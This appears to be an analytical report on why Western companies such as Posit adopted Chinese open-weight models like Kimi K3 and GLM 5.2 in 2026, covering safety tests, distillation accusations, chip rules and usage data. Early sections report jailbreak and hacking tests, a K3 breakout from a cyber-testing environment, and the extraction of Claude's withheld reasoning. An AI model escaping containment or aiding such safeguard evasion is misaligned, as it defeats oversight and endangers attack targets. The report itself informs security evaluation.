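GLM 5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals). But it never refused when CAISI tested it as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building a software exploit, with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

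K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks either. UK AISI and CAISI measured its skill with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first row's average for the leading US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

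| | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it chose | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and tripping an alarm carried no penalty, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations. The comparison also understates K3's relative usefulness to an attacker, because the testers measured the US models' full ability by switching off some safeguards that are on in the public versions. Because K3's weights are open, anyone who runs their own copy can remove its refusals altogether.

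Containment is a problem for both Chinese and US models. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that K3 broke out of a cyber-testing environment, and notes similar incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot responded to the worry about hacking by removing cyber-related material from the training data of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The company also argued that open-weight models help organisations find flaws in their own neglected software. The removal should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, since a user would have to teach the model the missing skills.

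Weak safeguards mainly endanger the people an attacker might target. They do not make an analyst's results less reliable, but they give governments a reason to restrict the models.

### Did Moonshot train on Claude's answers?

Distillation means training one model to imitate the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of secretly distilling American models on a huge scale.

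Anthropic made its first detailed distillation accusation against Moonshot in February 2026. It reported more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and said that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said the exchanges targeted capabilities including coding, tool use and data analysis. Anthropic's example of a typical distillation prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, explained its reasoning but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the accusation against them.

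The White House addressed the issue in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last as detection improved.

On 22 July, within a week of K3's launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He said the company had an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between access methods to avoid detection. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the US government was investigating Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that AI researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

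Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes his joke that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. His point counts strongly against the claim that Moonshot built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers, but less so against the claim that it added some of them late in training. Posit dates a Fable 5 test score to June, so the model may have been available earlier than Xia said.

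China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) denied the accusation on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it said the US claims lacked "any actual evidence" and that the US was applying a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It did not name those companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, almost seven times the February figure. According to Anthropic, some of them began as requests from Moonshot's customers, which Moonshot forwarded to Claude. Moonshot showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

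Anthropic says Moonshot also extracted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from customers. Claude instead returns a code that refers to the reasoning, so that later requests can draw on it. Moonshot allegedly saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full reasoning.

In the same month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation that names six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the companies' distillation campaigns. In their summary, they give specific purposes for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's campaigns but say only that Moonshot and Z.ai took part.

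This evidence makes it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but it does not show how much they improved K3. Anthropic says the forwarded requests went mostly to Opus models, and its account of Moonshot's campaign does not mention Fable, so Kratsios's specific claim remains poorly supported. Distillation also cannot explain K3's architecture, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developer built it.

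The case against GLM 5.2 is weaker. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning from Opus 4.8 over ten days in June. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 mid-month, so the extracted material probably came too late to affect it much, though it could have helped a successor.

The forwarding matters more to customers than the training. Anthropic says the forwarded requests contained sensitive information, including internal code and working login credentials from Chinese companies. It also says many of the user conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed into Claude came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Posit AI's subscribers avoid this risk because Baseten answers their requests with its own copy of K3. But anyone who tested a Kimi model through Moonshot's service that summer may have received some answers from Claude.

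Posit now sells Claude alongside a model from a developer that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Anthropic and the agencies accuse the Chinese developers, not the Western companies that run the weights.

### The accusation about chips

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms. Baseten runs K3 on the same chip. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that US officials had spent months examining whether companies were exploiting a loophole by shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

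The claim is specific about the chip and the country, but "likely" allows for the possibility that Moonshot used the chips for something else, such as serving customers. A host cannot check the claim by inspecting the weights, because they contain no record of the hardware used to train them.

### The debate over restricting Chinese models

The July accusations brought threats of sanctions and raised the question of whether US companies should be allowed to use Chinese open-weight models at all. Supporters of tougher measures could point to theft of American technology, as Kratsios did, and to weak safeguards. In February, Anthropic had argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these models, so it stands to gain from measures that restrict them.

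Nearly 200 US startups urged the US government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, arguing that this would make them less competitive, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry said some large multinationals also wanted US companies to be free to use the models. It cited these companies in its own defence, but they do have a real interest in cheap models.

The US government debated a ban but decided against it, according to a Mozilla report. Meanwhile, companies kept adding the models. GitHub began offering K3 fifteen days after Kratsios's accusation, and Posit followed four days later. The agencies' September advisory recommends ways to reduce the effects of distillation.

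A ban on hosting Chinese weights would have forced Baseten to shut down its copies of the models and Posit to remove them from its menu. Subscribers could have switched back to Claude in Posit Assistant within minutes, but they would have lost the saving over Opus 5. Anyone who had built K3 into their own code would have had to retest it with another model. Posit could also have offered an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo, though the quality would have been somewhat lower.

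Sanctions against Moonshot alone, if they prohibited dealings with the company, could have left large hosts unable to sign or renew the agreement that the K3 licence requires of them. GLM 5.2's MIT licence requires no such agreement.

China could also restrict the supply. In October, it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. The draft was still open for comment. If officials applied such rules to general models with strong hacking skills, Chinese developers might have to weaken those skills before releasing weights, or keep their best models in China.

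### The chip rule of 19 November

The US government tightened its rules on the computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Such data centres had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. Kratsios had described this kind of access in Thailand.

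The rule targets the supply of computing power to Chinese companies, so Posit and its subscribers can keep using the weights they already have. Baseten would have to look at the rule more closely if it rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, but Posit, for which it runs K3, is an American company.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Developers need many chips at once to train a large model and to test ideas beforehand. With fewer chips, they have to accept longer training runs or train smaller models.

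By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the proprietary models when Moonshot released its weights. If such a delay meant that the next, better open-weight model came six months later, the gap would reach about eight months just before its release. If it came a year later, the gap would reach about 14 months. Another developer could release a better model sooner, but the rule also applies to Moonshot's Chinese rivals.

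Posit would still have K3 in that case, but K3 would become worse value as Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger and cheaper models. The rules could also tighten further. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

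## Why Western developers adopt Chinese models: testing the explanation

Choices like Posit's have a common explanation, which runs as follows:

1. The best Chinese open-weight models are good enough for the work.
2. They cost less per task than proprietary models.
3. They respond faster.
4. Western companies can host them.
5. No Western open-weight model is as good.

Therefore, Western developers adopt them.

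K3 is good enough for most coding, but GLM 5.2 is further behind, and neither is proven in specialist work. K3 is cheaper than Opus 5 but not than Sonnet 5. Both models, when run on Baseten, stream text faster than Claude, but K3 took longer to finish tasks in outside tests. American hosts run both models.

These four claims could explain why a developer picks an open-weight model over Claude, but only the lack of a Western equivalent explains why that model is Chinese. The word "adopt" is also ambiguous, because a company can offer a model that few customers try, and those who try it may not come to rely on it.

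### Western open-weight models in August 2026

When K3 arrived, Posit AI already had a Western open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4. Other candidates were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the chip company Nvidia released in June. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) compared them with Kimi K2.6, an earlier and weaker model than K3, on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use:

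| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI (China) | 53.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 47.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google (US) | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 33.3 |

Posit offered a smaller version of Gemma 4 than the one in the table. Nemotron 3 Ultra also trailed GLM 5.2, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from Chinese developers.

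The gap was probably wider for coding agents. On the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, Moonshot reported 67.5 percent for K3 and 46.2 percent for GLM 5.2. Amazon (2026) later ran Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same benchmark and got 3.7 percent. Amazon was promoting a rival model and may have used a different setup, but these factors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

Even the American models released in the following months did not immediately match K3. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable US open-weight model to date. The model scored 56.6 percent on DeepSWE in Amazon's tests, above GLM 5.2 but below K3.

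The Western models had advantages for quick, simple work. Before its release, Nemotron 3 Ultra ran at more than 400 tokens per second on one host, about four times K3's speed on Baseten in the autumn. Gemma 4 cost a tenth as much as K3 and, unlike GLM 5.2, could process images of plots. Posit's August newsletter still recommended Gemma 4 for fast answers to simple questions.

Much of the gap came from what American companies chose to publish. Krywko points out that OpenAI and Google release open-weight models but keep their most capable ones for services they control. K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as Google's Gemma 4 31B. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Krywko that Moonshot chose differently because US export controls limit its supply of chips, and open weights let it reach customers through computing capacity that other companies have already paid for.

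### American models since August

Fortune (2026) reported that on the day of Posit's announcement, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Reflection AI, a US startup, released Beam in October, and Thinking Machines, another US startup, released Inkling 2 Small in November. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

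Amazon compared these models in its announcement. The last column covers private coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses. All scores are percentages except those on AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work that has its own scale.

| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA | Amazon's private coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
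| Ergo (US) | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 (China) | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US) | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open (US) | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 | 28.1 |
| Beam (US) | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 85.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's full comparison, but Ergo wins on all three private ones. Amazon considers the private tasks the most objective test because it kept them out of Ergo's training data. But Amazon also chose those tasks, and they may resemble the work it built Ergo for. On the private coding tasks, Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, compared with $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for K3.1 Pro.

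Ergo also beats GLM 5.3 on eight of the nine public benchmarks, though Z.ai has since released GLM 5.4, which Amazon did not include. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Agent Arena, an outside index of agent performance, ranks Ergo first among US open models but fourth among all open models and 32nd overall.

Ergo also appears to be stronger than the K3 that Posit added in August. According to Raschka, proprietary models had reached K3's score on that index by late April, but none reached Ergo's until Claude Fable 5 in June.

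The stronger American models come with more conditions than the weaker ones. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Muse Spark Open, much like K3, requires a separate agreement from hosts above $20 million in revenue (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Ergo has a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable-use policy, as Lambert and Florian Brand discussed in *Podcast #21*. A host that wants high quality and few conditions may still prefer a Chinese model such as GLM 5.2, which has an MIT licence.

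So when Posit made its choice, no Western open-weight model was as good as the Chinese ones. By December, only the very best Chinese models were still better than any Western one, and on some tests only slightly. If Western developers chose Chinese models because they had no alternative, some of them should now move to Ergo. It has been out for only a few days, so it is too early to tell whether they will.

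There is some sign of demand for US open-weight models. Amazon said customers had asked it for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Lambert recalls Amazon's chief executive telling investors that customers worry about long-term dependence on China. Amazon profits from that worry, but it probably would not have built a model of this size without expecting buyers.

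### Offering, trying and relying on a model

Posit's announcement is evidence that a Western company offered two Chinese models, but Posit gave no usage figures for them there or in its newsletter four days later. Posit takes the same 10 percent on every model, so it can afford to list one that only a minority of subscribers choose.

The August newsletter contains better evidence about how Posit expected people to use the models. Beyond its general advice to start with the most expensive OpenAI or Anthropic model, Posit matched models to needs:

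- for ambitious work where cost and speed do not matter, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol
- for ordinary coding and data analysis, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra
- for reading plots and images, one of Google's Gemini Flash models
- for the best open-weight model, especially for data analysis, Kimi K3
- for an open-weight model for coding without images, GLM 5.2

Posit recommends the Chinese models only to readers who already want an open-weight model. It does not name K3 as the usual choice for everyday analysis, even though it rates K3 above Opus 5 and sells it at Sonnet 5's list price. Many of Posit's staff stayed with Claude Opus 4.6, partly because they found it easier to communicate with.

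SemiAnalysis had a similar experience. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four benchmarks of agent work into one score, and K3 scored higher than Fable 5. The firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, saying that Anthropic's products around the model are better and that benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real tasks. K3 did not replace the model they were used to, even though it was cheaper and its benchmark results were good enough.

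Posit's subscribers can switch models in the middle of a project, so they need not choose one supplier. An analyst might plan a study with Opus 5 and give K3 the routine coding, which saves money on the coding without putting the planning at risk. The available evidence suggests that in August 2026 the Chinese models mostly supplemented Claude in this way. Only Posit's usage data could show how many subscribers stopped using Claude.

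### What other adopters did

GitHub added K3 to Copilot for reasons similar to Posit's, citing "frontier-level abilities on agentic coding" and cost-effective pricing. Individual developers could try the model at once, but GitHub left it off by default on its Business and Enterprise plans, where an administrator has to enable it before anyone in the organisation can select it. GitHub recommends that organisations first check open-weight models against their security, compliance and data rules.

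When Cognition added GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 to its coding agent Devin on 24 June, it encouraged people to try them by citing their scores on its own FrontierCode benchmark and making both free on its paid plans until 5 July. Usage during that period would have revealed little about whether customers would pay for the models. Pickaxe's *GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Kimi K2.5* gives a reason closer to Posit's. Pickaxe, whose customers build AI agents, had previously offered small versions of proprietary models as its cheap options. It added the Chinese models because they offered near-top quality at a fraction of the price.

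The Swedish host Berget competes on location as well as price. It runs K3 on what it calls sovereign Swedish infrastructure, at €3 per million input tokens and €15 per million output tokens. European customers can therefore use a Chinese model without sending data to China or the United States. Berget could not offer Claude on the same terms because it does not have access to Anthropic's weights.

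A host can also drop a model quickly. Berget launched GLM 5.2 in June, when the company considered it the leading open-weight model for general intelligence. Customers sent it a lot of production traffic, but its last day of service was 17 September. In *Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash are now generally available*, Olsson (2026) advised most users to move to GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs €0.25 and €0.50 per million tokens and accepts images, and to use K3 for the hardest problems.

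In the same month, Berget retired two American open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to free resources for newer ones. This fits the view that Chinese models beat other open-weight models on merit. It also means hosts have little loyalty to any developer. Berget could replace K3 with Ergo as easily as it replaced GLM 5.2, although customers would have to retest their prompts and agents.

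Cursor, which makes a coding editor, built its Composer 2 model, launched in March, from the weights of Kimi K2.5. This went much further than adding a menu entry. Cursor continued the pretraining and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. After outside reports about the model's origin, Moonshot confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It said Cursor used the weights through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

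Cursor relied heavily on the Chinese weights. It used its own computing power to improve them, and its customers used the result under an American product name. If Moonshot had stopped releasing models, Cursor could have kept the one it had but would have needed another base for the next version. SpaceX, which develops the proprietary Grok models, has since acquired Cursor, as Towards AI's *TAI #210* reported in June, so Cursor may need another base anyway or have one in-house.

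### What the adoption figures measure

Claims that Chinese models have overtaken American ones are based mainly on download counts, token usage and surveys. None of these would include a Posit subscriber's use of K3.

Most developers publish open weights on Hugging Face, whose spring report reviewed a year of activity on the site (Hugging Face, 2026). According to *Chinese Models Flip Open-Source Leadership*, Chinese developers' models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from February 2025 to February 2026, and American developers' models for 36.5 percent.

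Someone who downloads a model may use it every day or never open it. An automated test that downloads a small model each time it runs can add hundreds to the count, while Baseten can download K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. The count leaves out Claude and other proprietary models because nobody can download them. It also includes downloads by Chinese developers and ends months before Z.ai released GLM 5.2. It is fair evidence that developers around the world experiment with Chinese weights, but weak evidence that Western companies rely on them.

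Chinese models handled about 60 percent of the tokens (units of text) that US companies used in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Another estimate put the share at 63 percent in the first week of July, up from less than 10 percent a year earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight models.

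The figures measure actual use, and the rise is too large to dismiss. In December 2025, Tunguz (2025) found that all open models together had a stable share of 22 to 25 percent on OpenRouter, after a brief peak of 35 percent. But people who use a marketplace to compare dozens of models are more likely than others to choose cheap ones. The figures also exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through a large cloud provider.

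OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It handled about three trillion tokens a day when SUFE, a university in Shanghai, published its newsletter article *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*. Fireworks alone processed more than 40 trillion a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Even if OpenRouter's volume had tripled by then, Fireworks would have handled more than four times as much. Fireworks mainly sells open-weight models, so its volume is evidence that such models are popular in general, but the figure does not separate Chinese models from others.

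A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. If Chinese models handled 60 percent of tokens at a fifth of the average price of the rest, they would receive only about 23 percent of the money. Something like this seems to have happened on OpenRouter. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* found that Chinese open models had grown to more than half of usage since March, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 percent. People also use cheap models for tasks that would not have been worthwhile at Claude's prices, so a Chinese model's extra tokens do not always come from an American competitor.

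**Surveys.** In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports these results:

| | Open models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Share of those users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Developers who run them in production, calculated from the rows above | 40% | 45% |

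Open models are more widely used, but proprietary models lead in work that real customers depend on. Half of the developers used both, 29 percent used only open models, and 21 percent used only proprietary ones. This split is the best available evidence that the two usually complement each other.

The survey did not separate Chinese from Western open models in these figures, and it took place before K3 and GLM 5.2 came out. Its global average also combines regions with different results. Mozilla reported that adoption of open models was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89 percent, while Western Europe was one of only two regions where proprietary models were ahead.

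Only 17 percent of developers who used open models named poor performance as a challenge, while 27 percent named infrastructure costs, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent named maintenance. Large companies ran open models in production only slightly more often than small ones, at 57 percent against 53 percent, although they presumably have more money to spend on such problems. For proprietary models, the rate was 54 percent at small companies and 73 percent at large ones.

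SlashData concludes that the burden lies in running the models. Posit, GitHub and Berget remove most of that burden by selling access to hosted models. Western companies' ability to host Chinese models may therefore explain more of the models' adoption than a few more benchmark points would.

### Other reasons to want an open-weight model

Chinese models can give customers bargaining power even if they never use them, because the option to switch puts pressure on their current supplier. The software engineer Osmani quoted a developer who took Meta's low prices for its proprietary Muse Spark as a sign that the big companies were "feeling the GLM 5.2 heat". OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent within two weeks of K3's launch, and Anthropic then cut its prices too.

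The timing fits, but American companies also compete with one another, and better hardware and software lower everyone's costs. In December 2025, Tunguz observed that proprietary providers kept their pricing power even though open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper. If Chinese models have since weakened that power, it is probably because they became good enough to be a credible alternative, rather than because of their low price.

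Open weights also give customers some protection against price increases by the Chinese developers. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in list prices for an open model. Other hosts can keep selling a model at the old price if they have its weights and can cover their costs. Anthropic's customers would not have that option if Anthropic raised its prices.

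Adding K3 also reduced Posit's dependence on Anthropic, which until then had been the only source of powerful models in Posit AI. Posit has not given this as a reason for adding K3, but it would explain why a company might add a model that most subscribers do not use.

**Customisation.** Cursor needed weights it could retrain, which ruled out Claude at any price. Amazon's customers told it that open weights give them control, whether they want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that IT service companies are exploring whether smaller, more customisable models can help their customers control AI costs. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the freedom to inspect and modify a model among the causes of adoption, along with privacy and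 cost.

This explains Cursor's choice well but hardly explains Posit's, because Posit AI subscribers get K3 as a finished service and cannot retrain it. Someone who wants to adapt a model to classify survey answers would download a small one instead, and the Western models of August 2026 were strong candidates for that.

**Fear of losing access.** US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June gave developers a concrete reason to worry. AI Coding Daily's *I Tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026) tests whether open models would run on a MacBook with 24 gigabytes of memory, in response to the "Fable 5 ban". Z.ai released GLM 5.2 the same month, so it is hard to know how much of the interest in it was due to the restrictions and how much to the model's quality.

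Nobody can withdraw weights that a company has already downloaded. But Posit's subscribers do not have the weights, and by December Posit AI no longer offered GLM 5.2, though it still offered Claude. Chinese models also carry a political risk, since the US government had considered banning them that summer. A company that mainly fears losing access has good reason to choose an American open-weight model, now that there are better ones.

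Mozilla found that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model. Posit's history points to cost, since it was already considering open-weight models in May, when it could not match the big providers' prices. The first open-weight model it added was Gemma 4, so it was not looking for Chinese models in particular. It turned to Moonshot and Z.ai when it wanted something closer to Claude, and in August no Western developer had released an open-weight model that good.
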